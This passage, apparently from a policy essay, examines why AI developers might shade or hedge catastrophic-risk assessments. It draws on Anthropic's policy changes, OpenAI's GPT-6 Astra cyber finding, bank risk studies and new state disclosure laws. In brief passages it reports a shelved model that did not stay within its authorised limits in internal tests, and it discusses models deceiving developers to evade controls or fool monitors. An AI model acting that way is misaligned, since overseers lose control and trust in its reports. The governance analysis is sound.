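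A bad finding can still have consequences. If Anthropic rated the risk high in a Risk Report, regulators, journalists and customers would take an interest. If Anthropic goes ahead partly because its models add little to the risk that already exists, its directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Assessors may therefore be tempted to exaggerate how dangerous competitors' models are. Williams and Freund see this danger in the old escape clause, which would have given Anthropic an incentive to argue that it was adding little risk even when it wasn't. The same incentive seems to remain wherever version 3.0 lets Anthropic compare itself with competitors.

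Nobody has tested whether Anthropic's assessments became more candid. A fair test would compare its judgments on similar evidence before and after the change, but the new version also dropped the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher. Anthropic did so the same month it conceded that ruling out that capability had become uncomfortably subjective.

### Whether a finding needs a penalty behind it

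Critics reply that a candid report is of little use if it doesn't oblige Anthropic to act, because the company could become more honest about danger while doing less about it. Williams and Freund point out that the pause commitment made it embarrassing to release a model without adequate safeguards. An actual pause would also have been a credible warning to others, because no company would give up so much for show. They doubt that people would react the same way to a report that calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies the release anyway.

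Karnofsky thinks a pause by one company would send a much weaker signal than this suggests. In the political climate of early 2026, he expected a pause to make Anthropic look "deluded and over-alarmist" and to help its rivals raise money and hire. He can imagine circumstances that would justify a pause, but not a rule that would identify them in advance.

He also thinks that having to explain oneself can be enough to change behaviour. In May 2025 Anthropic wrote a report for its board and the public on why it believed its new safeguards met its standard. Since then, when colleagues have proposed loosening those safeguards, someone has often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. This carries no automatic penalty, but it discourages staff from making changes they can't defend while leaving them free to make others.

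Others were angrier about what they saw as a broken promise. One commenter under Karnofsky's post wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He said he had warned them that protection against state-backed hackers was unachievable and that Anthropic would change the standard before it had to meet it. Karnofsky answers that Anthropic could always revise the policy and that a pause by a single company was never one of his main goals, though he wishes the original had sounded less like a set of unilateral commitments. If a company rewrites a rule shortly before it would apply, readers of its safety assessments have less reason to believe its later commitments, including a promise to describe risks frankly.

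Critics also worry that companies could publish Risk Reports with little substance. Karnofsky accepts that the policy's wording doesn't force companies to write good reports, but he hopes that outsiders will compare them and shame the companies with the worst ones. Williams and Freund are less comfortable with this, because Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out. They would have liked some extra commitments that would take little effort, such as requiring board approval before Anthropic deploys models above a certain capability.

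Even so, their overall view of the new policy improved as they studied it. They first reacted negatively, mainly because it dropped the pause, but they came to think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep a commitment it won't follow. They now think the result depends on how Anthropic carries out the changes and whether other companies use them as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

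Williams and Freund were less worried than others, partly because they had never thought Anthropic likely to pause. But if nobody expected a pause, it's unclear why the possibility would put much pressure on anyone. Perhaps staff took the commitment more seriously than outsiders did, or dreaded having to invoke the escape clause or rewrite the policy in public just after an alarming result.

The disagreement largely depends on what Anthropic would have done after such a result. If it would have paused, it gave up a valuable protection in February 2026. But if it would have hurriedly rewritten its policy, the old commitment made the assessments less reliable and provided little safety in return. Karnofsky clearly expected something like the second outcome, writing that he didn't believe any frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy.

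### Banks that estimate their own risk

Banks face a similar conflict thousands of times a year, so researchers can measure its effects. Regulators require banks to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses when borrowers don't repay. Under the older rules, loans in the same broad category needed the same capital. The Basel II agreement, which Germany introduced in 2007, let large banks use their own models to estimate each borrower's probability of defaulting within a year. A higher estimate meant more capital, so reporting that a borrower was risky cost the bank money.

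Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, used a delay in the German reform. Supervisors approved the models one loan portfolio at a time, so for several years the capital a bank held against some loans could depend on its own estimates while the capital it held against others did not.

When a firm borrowed from two such banks, both estimated its chance of default, but only one had to hold more capital if its estimate was high. For the same firm in the same year, estimates that affected capital were 22 to 29% lower than estimates that did not, which reduced the capital requirement by roughly 12.5 to 17.5%. If regulators had used actual default rates instead of the banks' estimates, the banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital across all the loans under the new approach, an increase of 76%.

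The banks seem to have known they were understating risk. They charged higher interest on the loans they reported as less risky, which would be odd if they had believed their own estimates. They also understated risk most where doing so saved the most capital, and did so more under a version of the rules that gave them more discretion.

Yet there was no sign that bankers had lowered the estimates for existing loans, which did not change significantly when the loans moved to the new approach. The worst underestimates were for loans that banks made after the reform. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have something to gain from it. A safety team might similarly settle over time on test methods that tend to give convenient answers, while still reporting the results accurately.

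In *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, Plosser and Santos (2014) studied large loans in the United States that several banks had made together. They compared the default estimates that fifteen banks reported for the same loan at the same time between 2010 and 2013. Banks with less capital, which had the most to gain from a low estimate, reported lower risk. The gap between a bank with little capital and one with plenty could reach one percentage point, enough to improve a typical loan portfolio's capital ratio by as much as a third.

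The pattern remained when Plosser and Santos controlled for each bank's lasting characteristics, including its attitude to risk, which suggests that it doesn't arise simply because optimists run the banks with little capital. Those banks' estimates also did a worse job of explaining the interest rates on their loans, so the estimates were less informative as well as too low. The published version, *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018), reports the same pattern.

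Risk estimates can differ without being biased. Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, compared nine large US banks and found that their estimates of default risk for the same loans differed substantially, but only a few were systematically above or below the median. Two AI developers could likewise give quite different estimates of a similar risk without either one slanting its estimate.

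In *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017) studied trading losses, where estimates can be checked against actual results much sooner. Each bank reported a daily loss that it expected to exceed on only 1 trading day in 100. In a quarter with 63 trading days, a bank with accurate estimates should exceed that loss 0.63 times on average, however risky its trades are.

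Banks averaged 0.09 breaches a quarter before the financial crisis and 1.52 in 2007–2009. The average over all 497 quarterly observations from 2002 to 2013 was 0.54, which looks fine but obscures this rise. Some of the rise was surely because markets moved more violently than banks expected. To separate this from the effect of incentives, the researchers compared banks within the same quarter and allowed for lasting differences between them. When a bank's capital fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more breaches in the following quarter.

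The penalties provided another test. Regulators add little or nothing to a bank's capital requirement for up to four breaches in a year, and then start to impose scrutiny and higher capital. Banks just over this line had almost five times as many breaches in the next quarter as banks just under it. Begley and colleagues argue that the quality of a bank's model is unlikely to change so sharply at the line. But another breach adds less to the penalty once a bank is over the line, because the bank has already incurred much of it. Banks also understated their risk most when the whole financial system was under stress, when regulators most needed accurate figures.

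The percentages don't transfer directly to AI developers, but they suggest how much a moderate bias can matter. Lowering a 65% estimate by a quarter gives about 49%, which would change the determination of a company that considers both possible errors equally bad and so uses a 50% threshold. AI developers arguably have more room to understate risk than banks, whose estimates can eventually be compared with actual defaults and trading losses. But each bank estimate is one of thousands, while a threshold determination is rare and closely followed by many colleagues, some of whom might object.

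Behn and colleagues conclude that sophisticated rules can backfire when cheating is hard to detect. A cruder rule gives people less opportunity to slant what they report. For AI, such a rule might require strong safeguards on every new flagship model, whatever the tests show. It would burden some harmless models. Regulators replaced the old banking rules for a similar reason, because they treated safe and risky loans alike.

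### Acting before the evidence is clear

Anthropic did something like this in May 2025, when it activated stricter safeguards against the misuse of its models for chemical and biological weapons. The evidence was already ambiguous, and according to Karnofsky it was still ambiguous more than nine months later. Because Anthropic acted early, its assessors did not have to settle the question under pressure.

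Anthropic says that it could put the safeguards in place without an unreasonable burden on its operations. Under the same policy, the company acted on inconclusive evidence when a "yes" was fairly easy to act on, and one of its senior staff felt strong pressure towards "no" when the next "yes" might have meant a pause. Two cases with different threats can't prove much, but they fit the pattern that the declaration rule predicts.

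Precaution was less effective at persuading others. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would help it convince governments and other companies to act, but it found that its own uncertainty weakened its case.

The old threshold for AI research was whether a model could do a junior researcher's whole job. No benchmark could show this, so Anthropic asked its staff. According to its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, after follow-up questions, none of the 16 people surveyed thought the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. At first, three had thought this likely and two had thought it already possible. Anthropic contacted these five and reports that each either had an easier or different threshold in mind or became more pessimistic on reflection.

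The corrections may well have been right, since some of the five had given other answers that were hard to reconcile with such a high opinion of the model. But the system card describes follow-up questions only to the people whose answers suggested that the model had crossed the threshold, and some of the other eleven may have misunderstood too. Checking only those answers can bias the result even if every correction is honest. It would have been safer to question all 16 again, or a random few. Employees asked by a colleague to clarify an alarming answer can also guess which clarification would be welcome.

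This determination was less consequential than the later ones Karnofsky worried about. A "yes" would have required Anthropic to explain how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level, and Anthropic published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway.

### Two decisions about Astra

OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra because of a safety finding. On August 7, 2026, it said that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in the model. It expanded its tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) noted that this may have been the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

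By September 1, OpenAI had much stronger evidence. Astra got a perfect score on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in Astra's training data, so it built another test from 20 newer flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. During this test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In sessions led by experts, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system. These results took much less judgment to interpret than Anthropic's evidence on biology.

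OpenAI declared Astra Critical in the same post in which it said that the safeguards were good enough for release. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that the rollout began two days later with a limited set of organisations. By the time OpenAI announced the finding, it had already done most of what the finding required. That could be sensible, since the company treated the model as dangerous while it gathered evidence. But a company could also use this order to put off a formal finding until the finding no longer threatens the launch. The public record doesn't rule out either explanation.

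A Critical rating in cybersecurity also has some commercial value, because the skills that make Astra dangerous are useful to people who defend networks. OpenAI is giving selected defenders more access to them. A model's ability to help with biological weapons would be harder to sell, so we may not be able to infer from Astra's case how readily a company would declare the biological weapons threshold crossed.

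Once OpenAI had made the finding, the pressure could shift to its next judgment, whether the safeguards were sufficient. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick Astra into harmful cyber work, the model refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. This is a large improvement, but more than one request in twelve still got past the model's own refusals. OpenAI relies on further layers, including automated monitoring and tighter limits for risky accounts, to catch the rest. Whether these safeguards together "sufficiently" reduce the risk of severe harm is as much a matter of judgment as any threshold, and the launch was days away when OpenAI made that judgment.

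The delay is still some evidence against Karnofsky's expectation that no company would slow down significantly because of its own policy. The strength of that evidence depends on whether a few weeks counts as significant and on what caused the delay. OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks because of the Hugging Face attack in July. After such a public failure, another miss would have been far more damaging. This higher *M* lowers the cut-off for declaring a threshold crossed, so OpenAI might have slowed down even with a weaker policy.

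A stronger counterexample came within weeks, in late September, when Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do. OpenAI had praised GPT-6 Astra for this kind of restraint at the start of the month, so the result was awkward as well as expensive. Someone inside the company evidently reported the result clearly enough for the leadership to act.

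Shelving the model probably cost OpenAI less than it would have cost a company with nothing else to sell, since GPT-6 Astra was already on the market. OpenAI was also still under scrutiny for the July attack. The public hears about a case like this only because the finding reached the leadership without being softened. If a team had softened a similar result first, the model would have gone on sale on schedule, and nobody outside the company would have known about the problem.

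## Writing for regulators, courts and the public

Executives and directors can promote assessors or fire them. A regulator usually can't, but it can fine the developer or pass a report to prosecutors, and a court can order the developer to hand over its files. Until recently, AI developers mostly chose what outsiders would read. California and the European Union now require regular reports, and New York will do so from January 1, 2027.

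### What developers have to report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, has applied since January 2026. Its main duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish and follow a safety framework. With each new model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, which they can do in a system card.

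A risk is catastrophic under this law if a model could foreseeably contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control. OpenAI uses the same figures in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is why that document sets a lower threshold for harm than its Preparedness Framework.

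Another required report goes only to the state. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the company must send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. Companies file these summaries through a confidential portal, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

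Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The law defines these incidents mostly as events that have already hurt someone. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Many near misses therefore do not have to be reported.

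New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Wiley. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies much of SB 53 but is stricter in places. Developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each subject in their framework, and they need the state's agreement to file internal-use summaries on a different schedule. The state can also add reporting requirements by regulation, so it could require specific facts if summaries are vague.

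New York prepared to enforce the law in November 2026. It opened a registration portal on November 10, as Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reported. A week later, the state's attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

The European Union asks developers for more justification. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes how they can do so. Companies that sign the Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, send a model report to the European Commission's AI Office when they bring such a model to market. They must explain why the risks are acceptable, describe foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and say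 how they decided to go ahead.

| | EU Code of Practice | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model | Full report to the AI Office | Public summary of assessments and results | Public summary of assessments and results |
| Internal use | Part of the model report | Confidential summary, normally every three months | Confidential summary, due within 30 days of the end of each quarter |
| Serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours |
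| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (under the AI Act) | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

These duties let the writer decide much of what to include. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) points out that neither SB 53 nor the EU Code specifies what information about internal use a developer should disclose. The Code calls for a description of how the company has used a model and expects to use it, including to develop or evaluate other models. One company could respond with a paragraph about "coding assistance", while another could report the share of changes to its training code that no human had reviewed.

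US federal law has no comparable reporting system. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force.

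The next day, an official at the US Federal Trade Commission confirmed an industry-wide inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Axios reported that the inquiry had begun weeks earlier, before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack.

The commission enforces a general ban on deceptive business practices, and has used it against companies that broke their published privacy promises. It might be able to treat a broken safety promise the same way. If so, a voluntary commitment such as the accord could carry some legal risk for a company that publicly claims to follow it. Because of this possible risk, lawyers may advise the company to promise less.

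### Penalties for false statements

SB 53 and the RAISE Act ban "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it. Both exempt statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances.

In the earlier example of the 40 simulated networks, the assessor thought it 65% likely that the model had reached the High threshold. If the company published the shaded figure of 20% and a prosecutor found the assessor's notes, the company would struggle to claim good faith. The candid report would be fairly safe even if the model later turned out to be below the threshold, because the assessor believed the estimate and had reasons for it.

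The hedged report said that the model had "notable but uneven" ability and that the team could not rule out higher performance. A prosecutor could argue that it misled readers by leaving out the 65%, but would have no false figure to point to. The law therefore gives companies much more reason to avoid shading than hedging.

Courts have dealt with similar questions for longer under securities law. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact merely because it proves wrong. The opinion can still mislead investors if the company omits facts about how it formed that opinion, for example if it says "we believe our conduct is lawful" without having consulted a lawyer. Courts might read the AI laws similarly, in which case an assessment that rated the risk low but omitted the rising scores would be riskier for the company than one that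 mentioned them.

But courts also tolerate a good deal of vagueness. In 2019 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a shareholder suit against the insurer Cigna, partly because the company's statements about its commitment to compliance were too generic for a reasonable investor to rely on. A developer's statement that it "takes catastrophic risk seriously" is similarly generic.

Studies of company announcements suggest that the threat of lawsuits may lead managers to disclose bad news earlier but less precisely. Warning investors before reporting poor earnings can reduce the damages that shareholders might claim. Skinner (1994), in *Why Firms Voluntarily Disclose Bad News*, found that firms gave early notice of about 25% of large negative earnings surprises, compared with less than 10% of other results. However, they tended to give good news as a figure or a range for annual earnings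 and to describe bad news in words.

Being sued does not seem to make companies more forthcoming. *Shareholder litigation and changes in disclosure behavior* (Rogers and Van Buskirk, 2009) examined firms involved in 827 class actions and found that they gave investors less information afterwards, even though US law offers some protection for forecasts. These companies were free to stop forecasting, but an AI developer must still file its reports, so to disclose less it would have to cut back on detail.

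The size of the fines matters too. California's maximum of $1 million is at most 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue. Suppose a developer could avoid a $20 million delay by slanting a report. California's fine alone would not deter the developer, even if getting caught were certain. If the same developer had a worldwide turnover of $20 billion, the EU's maximum fine would be $600 million, and a 1 in 30 chance of paying it would cancel out the gain. Bad publicity and further lawsuits may deter a company more than either state's fine.

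Both states originally planned larger penalties. According to a California Assembly analysis, late amendments to SB 53 cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million and added the exception for good faith. New York cut its maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

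The lower fines weaken deterrence, but the good-faith exception probably helps candour. Without it, an assessor who honestly wrote "20%" could expose the company to a penalty if the model proved dangerous, so its lawyers would have a strong argument for removing every number. The exception could also protect assessors who have talked themselves into a convenient belief, as some participants in the accountability experiments seem to have done. Because these assessors would be sincere, a prosecutor would have to show that their belief was unreasonable, which is hard when competent experts disagree.

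The laws impose these fines on the developer, not on the assessor personally. The assessor feels the threat through managers and lawyers who review the draft and may care more about what the company could defend in court than about what a reader would learn.

### Documents that may end up in court

Accurate statements can create legal danger, as false ones can. If a model contributes to a disaster, the victims' lawyers will look for evidence that the company knew about the risk. An accurate internal memo such as "this model can probably do this, and our safeguards are weak" would be very useful to them. The company's lawyers therefore have a reason to discourage such memos even if everyone involved wants the published report to be truthful.

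The best-known recent allegations of this kind concern Meta's research on children. In September 2025 the Washington Post reported that two current and two former employees had given Congress documents about research on the company's virtual reality products. They alleged that about six weeks after the whistleblower Frances Haugen leaked Meta's internal research in 2021, the company changed its rules for studying sensitive topics.

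According to these allegations, company lawyers offered researchers two ways to reduce the legal risk. They could involve lawyers in a study, so that attorney-client privilege would protect the communications from opponents in court. They could also describe their findings more vaguely and avoid words such as "illegal" or "not compliant".

Jason Sattizahn, one of the former researchers, described an interview in which a teenager said that adults had sexually propositioned his younger brother on Meta's platform. Sattizahn said his boss had ordered the recording deleted. Meta replied that privacy rules require companies to delete information about children under 13 if they collect it without a parent's consent. It also said that the employees had stitched together a few examples to fit a false narrative. Meta said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including young people's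 safety, in its virtual reality division since the start of 2022.

The number of approved studies counters the charge that Meta stopped such research altogether. It is weaker evidence against the claim about wording, because a company could approve all 180 studies and still have lawyers edit the researchers' conclusions. A fair test would compare the researchers' drafts with the final versions.

In October 2025 a judge in Washington, D.C., ruled that attorney-client privilege did not protect certain messages in which Meta's lawyers had advised researchers on how to handle findings about harm to teenagers. Privilege does not cover advice that furthers a crime or fraud. Meta disagreed with the ruling, called the exchanges routine and appropriate, and said that nobody had deleted any findings.

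In a court filing that became public in November 2025, US school districts suing Meta described a 2020 study called Project Mercury, in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. The school districts allege that Meta then ended the research and did not publish the result. Meta says it stopped because the study's method was flawed. A company can have good scientific reasons to end a study, but it may also look harder for flaws when it dislikes the result.

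Meta's case is about social media, and nobody has shown that lawyers at an AI developer have had the same influence on safety assessments. But AI developers face a similar incentive, and they also have an incentive not to test, as the disclosure models predict. Privilege is a particular concern inside the company because, if only the legal department and a few managers may read a finding, the engineers who could fix the problem may never hear about it.

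The new laws counteract this in some ways. SB 53 and the RAISE Act allow companies to redact what they publish for reasons such as trade secrets and security, but require them to describe and justify the redactions and keep the original text for five years. These requirements do not help when nobody wrote anything down. The National Law Review advises developers to preserve their evaluations, records of safeguards and approvals, and the support for their public statements. A company that follows this advice would have more documents than before, because it needs them to show that it acted in good faith.

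Fear of litigation can therefore lead developers to document more but write less candidly. Lawyers may want a complete record of which tests the team ran and who signed off, but discourage assessors from speculating in writing about what could go wrong. Assessors would still keep the test logs, but they might leave out the 65% estimate.

### What happened when the Federal Reserve published its transcripts

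The US Federal Reserve is a rare case where we can compare how experts behave before and after they learn that the public will read what they say. Staff taped meetings of its Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates, to help write the minutes. The Fed's files held typed transcripts going back 17 years, but most members thought that nobody kept a full record. The chairman, Alan Greenspan, acknowledged the transcripts to Congress in October 1993, and the Fed then agreed to publish them with a five-year delay.

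Researchers can therefore compare discussions in which members did not expect an outside audience with later ones in which they did. The transcripts are especially useful for studying disagreement, most of which did not appear in the votes. In an earlier article on 1989 to 1997, Ellen Meade found that members formally dissented in about 7.5% of votes but disagreed in about 30% of cases during the discussion.

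Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, recorded whether each member of the Federal Reserve's interest rate committee voiced disagreement with Chairman Greenspan's proposal on rates. Members became less willing to do so after they learned in 1993 that the public would read the transcripts. A member who disagreed and turned out to be wrong would now leave a public record of it. A wish to hide disagreement from Greenspan doesn't explain the change, because he was in the room both before and after 1993.

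A simple comparison of two periods is weak because the economy also changed. If the right interest rate was easier to judge in the later years, members would have disagreed less anyway. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, therefore compared newer members with veterans at the same meetings. They expected publication to affect newer members more, because those members still had a reputation to build.

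They used a computer model to sort the words spoken at meetings under Greenspan, from 1987 to 2006, into 40 topics. The meetings have two main parts, one on the state of the economy and one on what to do about it. After 1993, the newer members came to the first part better prepared. Compared with veterans, they covered more topics and referred to data more often. In the second part, they contributed less to the back-and-forth, and their topics became more like Greenspan's.

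Publication thus led members to prepare more and to conform more. To find out which effect mattered more, Hansen and colleagues measured how far a member's choice of topics predicted what others, including Greenspan, talked about later. By this measure the newer members became more influential, which suggests that the benefit of preparation outweighed the loss from conformity. But influence is an imperfect measure of a discussion's quality. The forecasters in the process-accountability group were also more persuasive than others, but their forecasts were no better.

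The Fed waited five years to publish the transcripts, and the members were senior economists with secure positions. An assessor at an AI developer might fear a leak or a subpoena within months, so the effect on conformity could be stronger. But an assessor might be embarrassed by having stayed quiet, whereas a committee member can be embarrassed only by a bad forecast. An early warning in the record could protect the assessor's reputation after an accident.

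These findings suggest treating an assessment's description of the tests differently from the discussion of what they mean. Publication should help the description most, because readers want it to be well prepared and to refer to data. It could do more harm to the discussion, because a junior specialist may not want to disagree with the head of safety in public. A developer could publish its methods, results and final estimates, and let reviewers submit written objections anonymously, while keeping the discussion private.

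### Company staff who judge for the regulator

Aviation regulators lack the staff to check everything themselves, so the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some of Boeing's own employees certify on its behalf that parts of an aircraft meet the safety rules. These employees are supposed to represent the FAA when they do this work, but Boeing pays them and, since 2009, has also managed the unit they belong to.

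Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people in October 2018 and March 2019. In both, a flight-control system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down after receiving wrong data from a sensor. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published its investigation, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, in September 2020. It included a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39% of the authorised employees who responded perceived potential "undue pressure" and 29% were concerned about the consequences of reporting it.

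The committee also found that Boeing staff had discussed in 2013 how to describe MCAS. Because they worried that calling it a new function could lead to more certification work and pilot training, they decided to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing system. A Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA agreed.

The pressure continued after the crashes. In 2021, FAA officials interviewed 32 of the roughly 1,400 Boeing employees who did this work, and about a third of those interviewed reported pressure or obstacles to openness. By then, Congress had passed a law that gave the FAA the power to approve individual members of such units and banned managers from interfering with them. In February 2024, an expert panel concluded that Boeing's reorganisation of the unit had reduced opportunities for interference, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and the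 rankings that decide whom the company furloughs first.

The surveys measure how much pressure people felt, including pressure they may have successfully resisted, and the 2021 sample was tiny. Still, they suggest that giving an employee a formal duty to the regulator is not enough. Many of the Boeing staff worried about the employer that decided their pay, even though they also answered to a regulator that wanted accurate answers.

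California and New York do not ask any assessor to act for the state. The developer's staff write the summaries as employees, so they have even less formal independence than the Boeing unit had. If a legislature later gave AI assessors a role like the one in aviation, the panel's finding suggests that the law would have to address their pay and job security as well as whom they report to.

### Confidential and public reports

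According to the California Assembly analysis, late amendments to SB 53 removed assessments of the risks from internal use of AI models from the bill's public disclosures and replaced them with confidential summaries for the state.

There are good reasons for secrecy. A developer may have to describe where its monitoring fails, and publishing that would help an attacker or perhaps a misbehaving model. Charnock and colleagues add that public figures on how much computing power a company devotes to internal research could alarm its competitors and make them speed up. Confidentiality also removes some reasons for hedging, because the writer no longer has to worry about how customers, journalists or shareholders would read a blunt sentence.

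However, a confidential finding still reaches someone who can act on it. The banks that understated their risks were reporting to supervisors, not the public, and the internal auditors who softened their fraud ratings did so in private reports to the board's committee. A developer that expects a frank summary to lead to an investigation has a reason to soften it even if it stays confidential.

Under SB 53, a developer can report a high estimate of the risk from its internal use of a model in a quarterly summary without automatically triggering a fine, a pause or any other obligation to the state, as long as the report is accurate and the company follows its own framework. By the reasoning in the economic models, this should make candour less risky for developers. But a frank summary might also lead to no action, and assessors who notice this may stop putting much effort into the summaries.

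The accountability experiments also suggest that people prepare more carefully for an audience that knows the subject. The Office of Emergency Services deals mainly with disasters such as earthquakes and wildfires, so it may not know which missing test to ask about. New York has put its new AI office inside its financial regulator, which has long experience of examining companies. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a new research centre at Binghamton University will help the office review safety frameworks and will evaluate AI systems independently. If the centre's staff can run tests like those in a developer's report, developers will find it harder to leave out an awkward result.

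The advantage of public reports is that far more people can check them. A former employee or a rival's researcher may notice that a system card contradicts something they know. Nobody outside the state government can do this with a confidential summary. From January 2027, California will publish a yearly report with anonymised information about safety incidents, but the law does not require the report to include anything about the internal-use summaries. New York's yearly reports start in 2028 and may contain any information its AI office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, so they could include more.

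Charnock and colleagues propose a division between the two. Developers would publish high-level information and give sensitive details to regulators or trusted outside reviewers. Their list of useful disclosures includes:

- how long internal models usually work without a human steering them
- what proportion of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews
- whether staff have tried to make a model fool its monitors
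- how the abilities of internal models differ from those of public ones

Someone could check the answers to the first two questions against a log. A company can still choose a flattering definition of "review", but it can't answer "what proportion?" with "continued monitoring is appropriate". Specific questions like these may reduce hedging more than a larger fine for false statements would, because a hedged answer isn't false and so wouldn't be fined.

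Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that their division cannot remove every reason for reluctance. A company that lets its models run for days with little oversight may worry about what regulators will think, however securely they store the report. Charnock and colleagues argue that developers benefit from finding such practices before they lead to an incident. The company probably does benefit over several years, but it is less clear that a manager with a deadline this quarter does.

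Regulators would also learn more if they compared the reports they receive. A developer may soon describe the same model in a public system card, a confidential summary for California, another for New York, and a report for the EU. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. New York's law lets the state's AI office pass incident reports and internal-use summaries to other government bodies. California's law expressly allows the state to pass on incident reports and reports from employees, but that provision does not mention internal-use summaries.

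Comparing the four documents would discourage a company from telling one regulator less than another. It could also encourage the company's lawyers to use the same cautious wording in all of them. A regulator would then find no contradictions, but might learn very little from any of the documents.

### Anthropic's two frameworks

Some developers have responded to the new laws by separating their voluntary commitments from those the law requires. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic has a *Frontier Compliance Framework* for its statutory duties in addition to its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves a similar purpose.

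The separation matters because SB 53 lets the attorney general seek a penalty when a large developer fails to comply with "its own frontier AI framework". If the compliance document is that framework, then breaking a promise that appears only in the Responsible Scaling Policy is not automatically a violation. Anthropic's assessors can therefore write ambitious goals and frank criticism into the voluntary policy and its Risk Reports with less legal risk. But the company's boldest promises may then be the hardest for a regulator to enforce.

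If the Responsible Scaling Policy itself had been legally enforceable, Anthropic's lawyers would have had a reason to weaken it, because each new commitment would have added the risk of a fine. Putting the legal duties in a separate compliance framework avoids this, but it also makes it easier for the company to limit that framework to what it is sure to do anyway.

The ban on false or misleading statements covers what a developer says about catastrophic risk and how it manages that risk, including in voluntary documents. Anthropic could therefore face a penalty for describing a risk as low in a Risk Report when the report's writers believed otherwise, even though no law requires the company to publish Risk Reports in that form.

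Voluntary policies and statutory frameworks also differ in what they cover. According to Williams and Freund, version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped its references to cyber operations and to radiological and nuclear risks. California's definition of catastrophic risk includes all of these, so the statutory framework has to address them. Someone who read only the Responsible Scaling Policy, the better-known document, could conclude that Anthropic had stopped assessing them.

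Companies can change both kinds of framework. SB 53 lets a company weaken its statutory framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer that expects to miss a commitment can therefore change it first and explain why. Anthropic did much the same in February 2026 when it dropped its pause commitment, except that the law now requires the explanation.

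## Telling hedging from honest uncertainty

Assessors who fill a report with "may" and "cannot rule out" may know more than they wrote, or the evidence may support nothing more precise. A regulator can't tell which from the wording alone, because an assessor who privately puts a risk at 65% and one who has no idea how likely it is could write the same sentence.

### Calibration and resolution

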